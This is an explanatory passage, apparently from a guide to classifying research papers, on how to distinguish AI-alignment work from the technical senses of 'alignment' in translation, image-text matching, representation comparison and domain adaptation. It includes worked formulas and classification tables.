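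They then applied direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning. It makes the model more likely to produce the chosen text and less likely to produce the rejected text, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. No person judged which translation was better. The aligner rejected many of the human translations, and most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT.

The training reduced the errors it targeted. Three bilingual volunteers compared outputs for 100 difficult Chinese-to-English sentences without knowing which model had produced them. The share with no omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share with no hallucinations from 64% to about 76%. This was a favorable test, because GPT-4's coverage ratings on difficult sentences had improved most for Chinese to English. Over the full test set, one standard quality score rose slightly and another fell.

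A broad counter, who includes all preference tuning, should count this paper because the preference step affects the results. When Wu and colleagues simply fine-tuned the model on the chosen translations, it did clearly worse on the easier sentences. But a counter who requires *human* preferences would have to leave the paper out.

A strict counter, who includes only research on preventing AI systems from acting against human intent, would probably reject the paper by Wu and colleagues. They treat omissions as translation errors, and nothing in the paper suggests that the model is pursuing an aim of its own. There is a case for keeping the paper, because someone who asks for a translation wants all of it, and a model that skips a clause hasn't done what they asked. But if ordinary mistakes counted as acting against intent, most research on making models more accurate would meet the strict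 definition too. Adding "Errors of competence do not count" to the definition would let a strict counter avoid arguing over each such paper.

The paper also shows why it's risky to discard every hit that contains "word alignment". It belongs in a broad count of AI alignment research, but its abstract uses "alignment" only in the older sense of links between words. A search for "alignment" would find the paper, and a filter for the older sense would then remove it.

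## Recognizing cross-modal alignment of images, text and sound

Cross-modal alignment pairs items from different modalities, whereas most of the matching described so far pairs text with text. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as a way something happens or people experience it. These papers usually deal with written language, images and recorded speech, but touch-sensor readings would also qualify.

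### Explicit and implicit alignment

Baltrušaitis and colleagues define alignment as finding which parts of an item in one modality correspond to which parts of an item in another, and they distinguish two types.

In explicit alignment, the task is to match the parts. For example, a system might match each step of a recipe to the stretch of a cooking video that shows it. In implicit alignment, the matching is one step in another task. A system that searches for photos by description may match words to regions of each photo, but its user sees only the ranked photos. Attention in neural translation is also implicit alignment.

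Some explicit methods come from translation research. One system in the survey used a modified IBM model to link words to objects in a video.

The distinction helps predict where the word will appear. A paper on explicit alignment will probably have "alignment" in its title or abstract. A paper that uses implicit alignment may mention it only in the methods section, where a full-text search will find it.

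Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, later divided cross-modal alignment into three categories. Discrete alignment connects elements with clear boundaries, such as words and the objects in a picture. Continuous alignment handles signals without clear boundaries between elements, and includes the forced alignment of speech. The third category, contextualized representations, covers models that learn the connections between elements to represent them better, often as a hidden step in another task. It includes much of what the earlier survey called implicit alignment.

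### Contrastive training, with a worked example

Contrastive training teaches a model to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. Later papers often mention two systems trained this way. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's ALIGN.

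Both systems have two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both train in roughly the same way:

1. Take a batch of *N* images with their captions.
2. Turn each image and each caption into a vector of the same length.
3. Compute the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every image *i* and every caption *j*. This gives an *N* × *N* matrix with the true pairs on the diagonal.
4. Divide the similarities by a number called the temperature, *τ*, and convert each row into probabilities that add up to 1. Do the same for each column.
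5. Adjust both encoders to raise the probabilities of the true pairs.

The loss for matching images to captions is

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) ].

This is a cross-entropy loss, which is small when the true caption gets a high probability. The loss for matching captions to images is the same except that it uses columns instead of rows. Using both makes the overall loss symmetric.

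Suppose a batch has two pairs, with these similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With a temperature of 0.5, the first row becomes 1.8 and 0.2, and the second becomes 0.4 and 1.6. The probability of image 1's own caption is then exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(0.2)), or 0.83, and the probability of image 2's own caption is 0.77. The negative logarithms are 0.184 and 0.263, which average 0.224. In the columns, the probability of each caption's own image is 0.80, for a loss of 0.220.

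CLIP averages the losses from the two directions, so its loss is about 0.22. ALIGN adds them, so the same batch would give 0.44. If matched and mismatched pairs had the same similarity, CLIP's loss would be 0.69. With the original similarities, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce CLIP's loss to about 0.001. Jia's team had the model learn the temperature instead of setting it by hand.

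Real batches are much larger. ALIGN's had 16,384 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 16,383 wrong ones. The pairs came from a lightly filtered collection of 1.8 billion images and their descriptions from the web. One description was "motorcycle front wheel", and another began "thumbnail for version as of". Training treats both as correct captions. The model learns to match each image with whatever text came with it, and this training doesn't involve anyone's wishes about how an AI system should behave.

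Jia and colleagues tested ALIGN on image retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a caption. On a standard set of 1,000 photos, it ranked the right picture first 75.7% of the time without further training, compared with 68.7% for CLIP. Researchers call this measure "recall at 1".

Most search engines ignore capitalization, so a full-text search for the stem "align" also returns papers that mention the system ALIGN ("A Large-scale ImaGe and Noisy-text embedding") only as a baseline.

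### The "alignment stage" of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. Developers often build one by combining an existing image encoder with an existing language model. The language model can't use the encoder's vectors directly, so developers add a small network between the two, called a connector, projector or merger. Many call the stage that trains this network "alignment".

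*Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which describes a model for Basque, gives the usual reason for this stage. Training only the connector aligns the encoder's vector space with the language model's, so that the language model doesn't receive unfamiliar input in the next stage, when its own training resumes.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for a family of models from Alibaba. "Stage 0: Vision-Language Alignment" trains the merger on about 67 billion tokens (small units of text and image data), or about 3% of the roughly 2.2 trillion tokens in the first four stages. In *LoopVL* (2026), Qian, Gong and colleagues also start with a "Visual Language Alignment" stage, in which they train a connector that turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 1,536. *GroundAnything* (2026), a paper on locating things in images, has a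 stage called "vision-language connector alignment".

A search of abstracts for "alignment" would find only some of these papers. The Qwen3-VL abstract uses the word three times, once for connecting vision to language and twice for matching video to timestamps. The LoopVL abstract doesn't contain the word, so only a full-text search would find its alignment stage.

Later training of the same model may be "alignment" in another sense. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025), a review of models that read documents and other images containing text, names modality alignment, instruction alignment and preference alignment as training stages. Modality alignment is cross-modal, while preference alignment is preference tuning. A counter who sees "alignment stage" in an abstract has to check which stage it is.

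### Terms that give these papers away

| Term in the abstract | What it usually refers to | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "image-text", "vision-language" | Matching pictures with captions, or training a connector | Preference tuning of models that read images |
| "video" | Matching scenes with sentences or times | Preference tuning of models that watch or generate video |
| "audio" | Matching sounds with words or pictures | Safety tests of models that listen to speech |
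| "retrieval" | Finding the picture that fits a caption, or the reverse | Chatbots that look up documents to stay truthful |
| "contrastive" | Training on matched and mismatched pairs | Preference tuning, which also learns from pairs |
| "grounding" | Tying a phrase to part of an image or video | Checking a chatbot's answers against its sources |

These clues are weaker than the ones for word alignment, because plenty of AI alignment research involves images and sound. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) surveys work on images, video and audio, nearly all of which would count under a broad definition of AI alignment research. The paper by Carlini and colleagues on tricking aligned chatbots, which would count even under a strict definition, includes attacks that use altered images.

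Two clues together are more reliable than one. An abstract that mentions both "contrastive" and "retrieval" but not preferences, harm or human values is very likely about cross-modal alignment.

### When an image generator follows its prompt

Many papers on image generators use "text-image alignment" to mean how closely an image follows its prompt. If someone asks for three trees and gets five, alignment is poor. This looks like the older sense of matching a picture to a text, but researchers often improve this alignment with preference tuning.

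"Alignment" can also refer to preference tuning. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) surveys ways of aligning image generators with human preferences. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), another survey, groups two popular training methods into a "preference-alignment family".

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" in three senses in its abstract. The paper aims to align image generators with human preferences and reports better "prompt alignment". It also measures the "alignment" of two gradients, meaning how closely two proposed changes to the model point in the same direction.

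*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a good test for a written definition. Ordinary direct preference optimization shows the model two pictures for one prompt and teaches it to favor the better one. People usually have to choose the better picture, which is expensive. Cheng Xian's team instead used one picture and two prompts. The preferred prompt was the picture's original caption, and a language model wrote a mismatched one, for example by changing "inside" to "outside".

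If *x* is the picture, *c*⁺ the true caption and *c*⁻ the altered one, the loss is

−log σ( *β* log [*p*(*x*|*c*⁺) / *p*₀(*x*|*c*⁺)] − *β* log [*p*(*x*|*c*⁻) / *p*₀(*x*|*c*⁻)] ),

where *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the original, *β* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the picture more likely given the true caption and less likely given the altered one. The generator can't compute these probabilities directly, so the team estimated them from how well it removes noise from the picture. They report better prompt fidelity and higher human preference scores than the standard methods.

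A strict counter should reject this paper because a model that draws the wrong number of trees is making a competence error. A counter who requires papers to use human preferences should also reject it, because nobody chose between outputs.

The broad target is harder to apply. It covers training on judgments of which *output* is better, but here the model compares two *inputs*, so a literal reading excludes the paper. That seems arbitrary, because the method is a small change to direct preference optimization and has the same purpose. I expect most people using the broad target would want to include the paper, and they can do so by changing the definition to "which output, or which match between input and output, is better".

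*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is a similar paper, about making pictures that fit the prompt and look good. Its abstract begins with the claim that image generators struggle to align with "nuanced user intent". A strict definition that mentions "the intent of its developers or users" seems to include the paper by mistake, but the rule that errors of competence don't count excludes it.

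### When a vision-language model invents things

Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. Given a picture of an empty road, a model might report a car, because roads and cars often appear together in its training text. Researchers also use preference tuning to treat this problem, and some of them describe the result as better cross-modal alignment.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, use both senses in a single sentence of their abstract. They complain that existing methods align responses with human preferences while neglecting "image-text modality alignment". Their own method makes three comparisons for each example:

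- the original image against one in which an image generator has removed or replaced some of the objects
- the original instruction against one that a language model has altered
- a good response against a worse one

The method applies direct preference optimization to each comparison and adds up the losses, giving extra weight to the words for key objects. The reported reductions in hallucination rates are 85.9% on one benchmark and 49.8% on another.

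This paper fits the broad target even on a literal reading, because one of the three comparisons is between responses. If the count also requires human preferences, someone reading only the abstract would include the paper because it mentions "two human preference datasets", but someone who read the methods section would exclude it. According to that section, a model ranked the responses in one dataset, and the other used responses that a model produced from altered images and instructions. Experts checked only a sample.

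Someone counting strictly faces much the same choice here as with the translation model that left things out. The abstract presents the problem as one of trustworthiness, but Wu and Shi's team attribute it to a poor connection between image and text and to faulty tendencies from the language model, which are again errors of competence.

| Target | Cheng Xian and colleagues | Wu, Shi and colleagues |
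|---|---|---|
| Strict | Reject | Reject if errors of competence don't count |
| Broad, including all preference tuning | Depends on the wording | Keep |
| Broad, but human preferences only | Reject | Reject after reading the methods |

More recent papers raise the same problem. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses "severity-aware alignment" to mean preference tuning that accounts for how serious each hallucination is. On one test, tuning lowered the hallucination score from 35.9 to between 25.1 and 26.9, but the tuned models also covered less of what was in the pictures. On another test, the original model did slightly better. Despite these mixed results, the paper belongs in a broad count of alignment research, which includes attempts at preference tuning whether or not they work.

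*PEA-DPO* (2026) opens its introduction with the importance of aligning models with "human values", but the problem it addresses is that models attend too little to the image. Anyone counting alignment research should label a paper by the problem it works on, because an opening line about human values is easy to add.

Some reviews avoid these cases with a rule. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) excludes "multi-modal alignment" because it isn't between humans and AI. That rule works for papers on training a connector, but it doesn't settle whether to count a paper that tunes on preferences to improve the match between image and text. Dönmez and Falenska required text as the medium, which would exclude both papers in the table. Their rule is easier to apply, but in a general count of AI alignment research it would also remove studies of chatbots that misbehave when shown a doctored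 image.

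## Recognizing representation alignment between models, brains and people

Of the older senses of "alignment", representation alignment is the hardest to classify, because researchers often compare an AI system with people. They use terms such as "human-machine alignment", and some argue that the work bears on whether AI systems can share human values.

### What a representation is

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a system. When a model processes a photo of a dog, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. When a person looks at the same photo, a brain scanner can record another list, one for each small block of tissue.

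Researchers can compare two systems by how each groups the same items. If both respond to a dog much as they respond to a cat, and quite differently to a car, their representations agree to that extent. Researchers can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists have different lengths and the fifth neuron in a model has no counterpart in a brain.

### Representational similarity analysis

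Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, representational similarity analysis, in 2008. It works as follows:

1. Show both systems the same set of items and record their responses.
2. Within each system, calculate how different the responses to each pair of items are. This gives a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.

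The invented example below has three items, and therefore three pairs. Larger numbers mean more different responses.

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |

Model A uses a different scale from the brain but puts the pairs in the same order, so its rank correlation with the brain is 1. Model B reverses the order, so its correlation is −1.

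Real studies use more items. One test in *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses 50 photos, which make 1,225 pairs. In an early application, Kriegeskorte's team showed monkeys and people the same pictures of objects, recording from the monkeys' neurons with electrodes and from the human brains with a scanner. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two species had aligned representations in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects.

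### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularized a related measure for comparing neural networks, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* be a table of one network's responses, with a row for each item and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, so that every column adds up to 0, the linear version of CKA is

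‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose each network has only one neuron, so every product in the formula is a single number, and the first network's centered responses to three items are (−1, 0, 1).

| Second network | *Y*ᵀ*X* | *X*ᵀ*X* | *Y*ᵀ*Y* | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 / (2 × 8) = 1 |
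| (1, −2, 1) | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 / (2 × 6) = 0 |

In the first row, the second network's responses are twice as large but follow the same pattern, so the score is perfect. In the second row, the networks group the items differently. The first network's responses differ most between items 1 and 3, while the second network responds identically to those two and differently to item 2.

CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale, but not every linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignored all invertible linear transformations would be useless for wide networks, because it would give every pair of networks the same score if both had at least as many neurons as there were test items. In their experiments, CKA matched the corresponding layers of networks that had started from different random settings, where earlier measures failed.

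The word "alignment" in the measure's name refers to similarity between kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are, and not to human intent. Kornblith and colleagues trace the measure partly to work on kernel alignment by Cristianini and colleagues in 2002, more than a decade before the phrase "AI alignment" appeared. In an abstract, "kernel alignment" or "representational similarity" usually indicates this older sense. The exceptions are papers that use these tools for AI alignment, such as to find out what safety training changes inside a chatbot.

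Even a search for the exact phrase "AI alignment" can return work on representation alignment. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports on "AI–AI alignment", meaning similarity between the representations of different models. A full-text search would probably return this paper, because many search engines treat a dash as a space.

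### From measuring alignment to increasing it

The methods so far measure alignment without changing either system. Researchers can also train one system to make its representations more like another's. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an approach between these two, which they call bridging, that maps two systems into a shared space so that researchers can compare them directly. Neuroscientists do this with scans of different people's brains, using the same Procrustes method that translation researchers apply to word vectors.

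Training to increase alignment has become common in image generation. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced a method called REPA for diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise. They began by measuring. Using a relative of CKA, they compared an existing generator with DINOv2, a model trained to extract useful features from images. The agreement was weak, and it was still weak after 7 million training steps. REPA increases it during training:

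1. Give a clean image to DINOv2, which produces a vector for each small patch of the image. DINOv2 itself doesn't change.
2. Give a noisy version of the same image to the generator, and take its internal vectors for the same patches from an early layer.
3. Pass the generator's vectors through a small network that makes them the same length as DINOv2's.
4. Reward the generator for similarity between the two sets, as well as for removing the noise.

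If *y*ₙ is DINOv2's vector for patch *n*, *h*ₙ is the generator's converted vector and there are *N* patches, the training loss is

*L*(noise removal) − *λ* (1/*N*) Σₙ sim(*y*ₙ, *h*ₙ),

where sim is a similarity score and *λ* sets how much the match counts. With this addition, a generator needed fewer than 400,000 steps to match one that had trained for 7 million without it, a speedup of more than 17.5 times. The generator learns to imitate another model's view of an image, and nobody's wishes about how AI should behave enter into it.

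*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) investigates why this works by comparing 27 teacher models. The quality of the generated images correlated much more strongly with measures of spatial structure, meaning how the patches of an image relate to one another, than with the teacher's accuracy at recognizing what an image shows. The absolute correlations were about 0.85 to 0.89 for spatial structure and 0.26 for recognition accuracy. Researchers had usually assumed that more accurate models would make better teachers. In one experiment, mixing more information about the whole image into each patch raised the teacher's accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but made the generated images worse.

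In *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026) built on the same distinction. They gave the generator a summary of the whole image as an extra input and kept REPA's training term, which they found helps mainly with the differences between patches. Their version needed at most 200,000 steps to reach the image quality that REPA reached after 4 million.

Other successors change where or when the matching happens. *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer to align as training proceeds. A method called HASTE stops the alignment partway through training, according to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026). The technique has also spread to medicine, where *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (Caetano and colleagues,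 2026) uses it to generate endoscopy images.

The vocabulary of these papers is easy to misread. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), another survey, warns that continuing the alignment late in training may limit what a model can generate. A reader who knew only the newer meaning of "alignment" could take this as evidence that safety training makes models less capable. The phrase "teacher supervision" in Hu and colleagues' abstract could likewise suggest human oversight, but the teacher is another model. Clues that a paper is about representation alignment include "diffusion transformer", "DINOv2", "REPA" and "FID", a standard score for image quality. None is conclusive alone, since researchers also tune image generators on human preferences and report some of the same scores.

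### The case for counting it

Some researchers think AI alignment depends partly on what happens inside a model. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that people usually judge from a system's outputs whether it shares human values. Those outputs may look fine in a limited test even if the system would behave differently elsewhere. Two systems can also produce the same output in different ways, as two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list.

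*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which an image classifier had learned to associate the word "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf photos. Such a classifier would look accurate until someone showed it a wolf on grass, but examining what it relied on could reveal the problem sooner.

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They compare this to an adult and a young child dividing juice. The child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Both may want a fair division and still disagree about which one is fair. Training on human feedback may not solve this, because it rewards behavior. Nobody knows exactly how that feedback changes a model's concepts, or whether it encourages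 human-like ones.

Working on representations might also be a more direct way to change behavior. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite 2023 research in which Zou and colleagues looked for patterns related to honesty inside models, then manipulated those patterns to make the models more honest. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that giving models more human-like representations could at least be a first step toward such interventions.

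### The case for leaving it out

By contrast, the review *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* covers what models output and excludes work on "the neural network's intermediate representations". It also excludes "embedding-based" explanation and evaluation, although it includes research on helping people understand AI systems.

The review presents this as a matter of scope and gives little argument for it, but other parts suggest two reasons. It defines the goal of alignment as AI systems doing what people morally ought to do, which is a standard for conduct. It also says that some risks and harms emerge mainly when people interact with AI systems. For instance, a biased hiring system harms applicants through its decisions, whether or not it represents them the way a human recruiter would.

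Researchers on the other side concede points that support this case. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs. Rane and colleagues accept that matching representations don't prove that a model uses concepts as people do. They also note that people disagree about values, sometimes violently, even though they see the world in similar ways. Shared concepts therefore can't be sufficient for shared values, even if they turn out to be necessary.

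The wolf example is a good reason to look inside a model, but a weaker reason to make its representations resemble a person's. Someone could find and fix the reliance on snow without making the rest of the classifier more human-like. Relying on snow is also an error of competence, and a strict count of alignment research leaves out such errors.

Neither side's arguments justify counting or excluding the whole category. Counting all of it would include REPA and its successors, which are about making better images faster. Excluding all work on internal representations would leave out the honesty research, which is meant to make a model behave as people want.

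### Labeling by stated aim

A better rule is based on the researchers' aims. A paper on representations counts if its abstract presents the work as a way to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. This aim must be part of the paper's own argument, method or findings, so a passing remark about safety isn't enough. A paper does not count if its only stated aims are to understand brains or models, make a model more human-like, or improve its performance.

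Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) wrote *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* to help test computational models of how the brain processes information against measurements of brain activity. The paper is about understanding brains, so it doesn't count as AI alignment research. The newer paper on teaching the vision model CORnet doesn't count either, although "model-brain alignment" in its title makes it a more likely search hit. There, "alignment" means making a model more like a brain, not making it do what people want.

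In the REPA abstract, Yu and colleagues state that they aim for faster training and better images. The paper doesn't count under the strict target. It doesn't count under the broad one either, because no human or machine judges which of two outputs is better.

*Concept Alignment* argues in its abstract that AI systems must share human concepts before they can share human values. The paper counts as AI alignment research because value alignment is the goal of its argument. The strict definition suggested earlier mentions only the "intent" of developers and users, so a literal reader might reject the paper. Adding "or values" to the definition would prevent this.

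| Abstract | Stated aim | By stated aim | By the outputs-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nili and colleagues | Test models of the brain | Reject | Reject |
| Yu and colleagues | Train image generators faster and better | Reject | Reject |
| Rane and colleagues | Prepare for AI systems that share human values | Keep | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the abstract doesn't specify whether aligning concepts means changing a model's internal representations or testing how it uses words. Someone applying the outputs-only rule would have to read the paper, which discusses both, but a paper's stated aim is easier to judge from its abstract.

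The rule still produces some awkward results. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* provides much of the argument for counting this research, but its abstract doesn't mention human values or safety. The abstract covers how to measure similarity between representations, whether similar representations lead to similar behavior, and how to increase similarity. A count based on abstracts should exclude the paper, but one based on full text might include it because it discusses value alignment.

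The label "representational alignment" isn't a safe reason to exclude a paper. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that matching a system's behavior to people's can count as representational alignment, because representations produce behavior. They cite training on human feedback as a widely used way to align behavior. A paper that follows their terminology could therefore use "representational alignment" for work that belongs in a broad count of AI alignment research.

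## Recognizing domain alignment between datasets

Unlike representation alignment, domain alignment usually involves one model and two collections of different items, which researchers try to make statistically alike. Many of these papers are about medical images and are easy to exclude. Others are harder to classify because AI safety research also studies models that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

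### When a model moves to another hospital

*Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that distinguish two types of lung cancer in small images of tissue. Hospitals process, stain and scan tissue differently, so their images differ even when the disease is the same. Researchers call this kind of mismatch domain shift. With one image model, classifiers averaged 82.72% accuracy when trained and tested on the same hospital's images, but 78.84% when tested on another hospital's.

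Domain alignment needs only unlabeled images from the second hospital, which avoids the time and expense of having pathologists label them for retraining. Vardi and colleagues fine-tuned the image model so that both hospitals' images produced similar vectors, which raised accuracy to 84.88%.

That is higher than the same-hospital figure, but the comparison favors the adapted model. The same-hospital classifiers used the original image model, and the adapted model had already processed the unlabeled test images during training. On images it hadn't processed, the gain was 5.33 points instead of 6.04.

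In this literature, the hospital with labels is the source domain and the other is the target domain. This use of "target" is unrelated to the target papers of a count.

### Why researchers try to shrink the distance

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in the target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

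ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(*h*) and ε_S(*h*) are the error rates of classifier *h* in the target and source domains, *d*(S, T) is a distance between the domains, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve across both domains. If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 8% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 15%.

Two classifiers of the kind under study may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The distance *d*(S, T) is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates over all pairs of these classifiers.

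The proof is short. Let *h*\* be the best joint classifier.

1. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source domain plus ½ *d*(S, T).
3. Their rate of disagreement in the source domain is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

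Researchers can measure the source error because the source data is labeled. They can estimate the distance from unlabeled data, for example by training a second classifier to identify which domain each item came from. If that classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close by this measure. Researchers can't measure λ without labels from the target domain, so they usually assume it is small and try to reduce the other two terms.

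### Three ways to do it

The first method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages. If φ turns each item into a list of features, the squared discrepancy is

‖E_S[φ(*x*)] − E_T[φ(*x*)]‖²,

where E_S and E_T are averages over the source and target domains.

Suppose the source values are 1 and 3, and the target values are 2 and 2. Both sets average 2, so if φ(*x*) is just *x*, the discrepancy is 0 even though the values differ. If φ(*x*) also includes *x*², the source averages are (2, 5), the target averages are (2, 4), and the discrepancy is 1. With a kernel (a similarity function), we can compare a huge number of such features without listing them. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

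According to the survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), an early neural version from 2014 used a linear kernel, which compares only ordinary averages. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) combined several kernels and applied them to several layers of a network. Vardi and colleagues used a variant that matches each class separately.

The second method, CORAL, is short for "correlation alignment". It compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, built it into neural networks with the loss

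‖*C*_S − *C*_T‖² / (4*d*²),

where *C*_S and *C*_T are the two covariance matrices, *d* is now the number of features, and ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, or the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1 in the source domain and both have a variance of 1 in the target domain. The covariance matrices are diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 1), and their difference is diag(3, 0). The squared entries of the difference add up to 9, and 4*d*² is 16, so the loss is 9/16, or 0.5625.

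Minimizing this loss alone would be useless, because a network could reduce it to 0 by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko therefore combined it with the ordinary classification loss during training. On a standard test with photos of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources, average accuracy rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.1%. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) uses the same loss to adapt a model to sites with different scanners and patients.

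The third method is adversarial. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, based it on Ben-David and colleagues' theory. Their network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier that predicts which domain each item came from. Training improves the label predictor and the domain classifier, but it also changes the features to make the domain classifier worse. A "gradient reversal layer" does this by flipping the sign of the domain classifier's training signal before it reaches the feature extractor. If a well-trained domain classifier still fails, the features carry little information about which domain an item came from.

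This method is also still in use. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies it to eye scans from different devices. Classifiers trained on one device did poorly on another without adaptation. With adaptation, accuracy ranged from 87.75% to 96.06% across three pairings.

### When aligning domains fails

Shrinking the distance can cause errors when the classes occur in different proportions in the two datasets. Suppose half of the source images show cancer type A, compared with 70% of the target images. If the features from the two hospitals have the same distribution, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of images as type A in both. If that share is 50%, at least 20% of the target labels are wrong. Whatever the share, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 20%.

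Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (*d*_Y − *d*_Z)²,

where *d*_Y is the distance between the class proportions, *d*_Z is the distance between the features, and *d*_Y is at least as large as *d*_Z. Better alignment makes *d*_Z smaller, which raises the minimum error. When they trained an adversarial network to recognize digits, accuracy in the target domain rose quickly, peaked and then slowly fell, while training accuracy in the source domain kept improving.

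Vardi and colleagues tested a 70/30 split between the two cancer types in the target hospital, after training on balanced source data. Their method still helped, but the gain shrank from 6.04 points to 1.69.

Alignment can also mix up the classes when the proportions are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source items are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target items lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 if between −½ and 1½" classifies every item correctly in both domains.

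Adding 1 to every source item and subtracting 1 from every target item makes both sets cover the range from 0 to 1, so they match exactly. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source domain and the lower half of the target domain. Any answer for a given number is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1 while the distance has fallen to 0.

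Papers on the failures of domain alignment can look like criticism of safety training. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) warns that when class proportions differ, "the better the alignment of feature distributions, the worse the joint error". The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names "over-alignment" as the main risk of matching features. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, has a section on why "adversarial alignment" often hurts rare classes.

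### Terms that give these papers away

| Term in the abstract | What it usually refers to | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "source domain", "target domain" | Data with labels, and the data the model has to work on | Preference tuning that carries judgments from one language or task to another |
| "unsupervised domain adaptation" | Adapting a model without labels from the target domain | Hardly anywhere |
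| "domain-invariant" | Features that look the same in both domains | Models of human preferences meant to work in many settings |
| "maximum mean discrepancy", "CORAL" | Distances between two sets of data | Tests of whether two chatbots' outputs differ |
| "transfer" | Using a model on new data or a new task | Work on whether an attack on one chatbot also works on another |
| "distribution shift" | Any difference between training data and later data | Work on whether a model keeps its intended goals in new situations |

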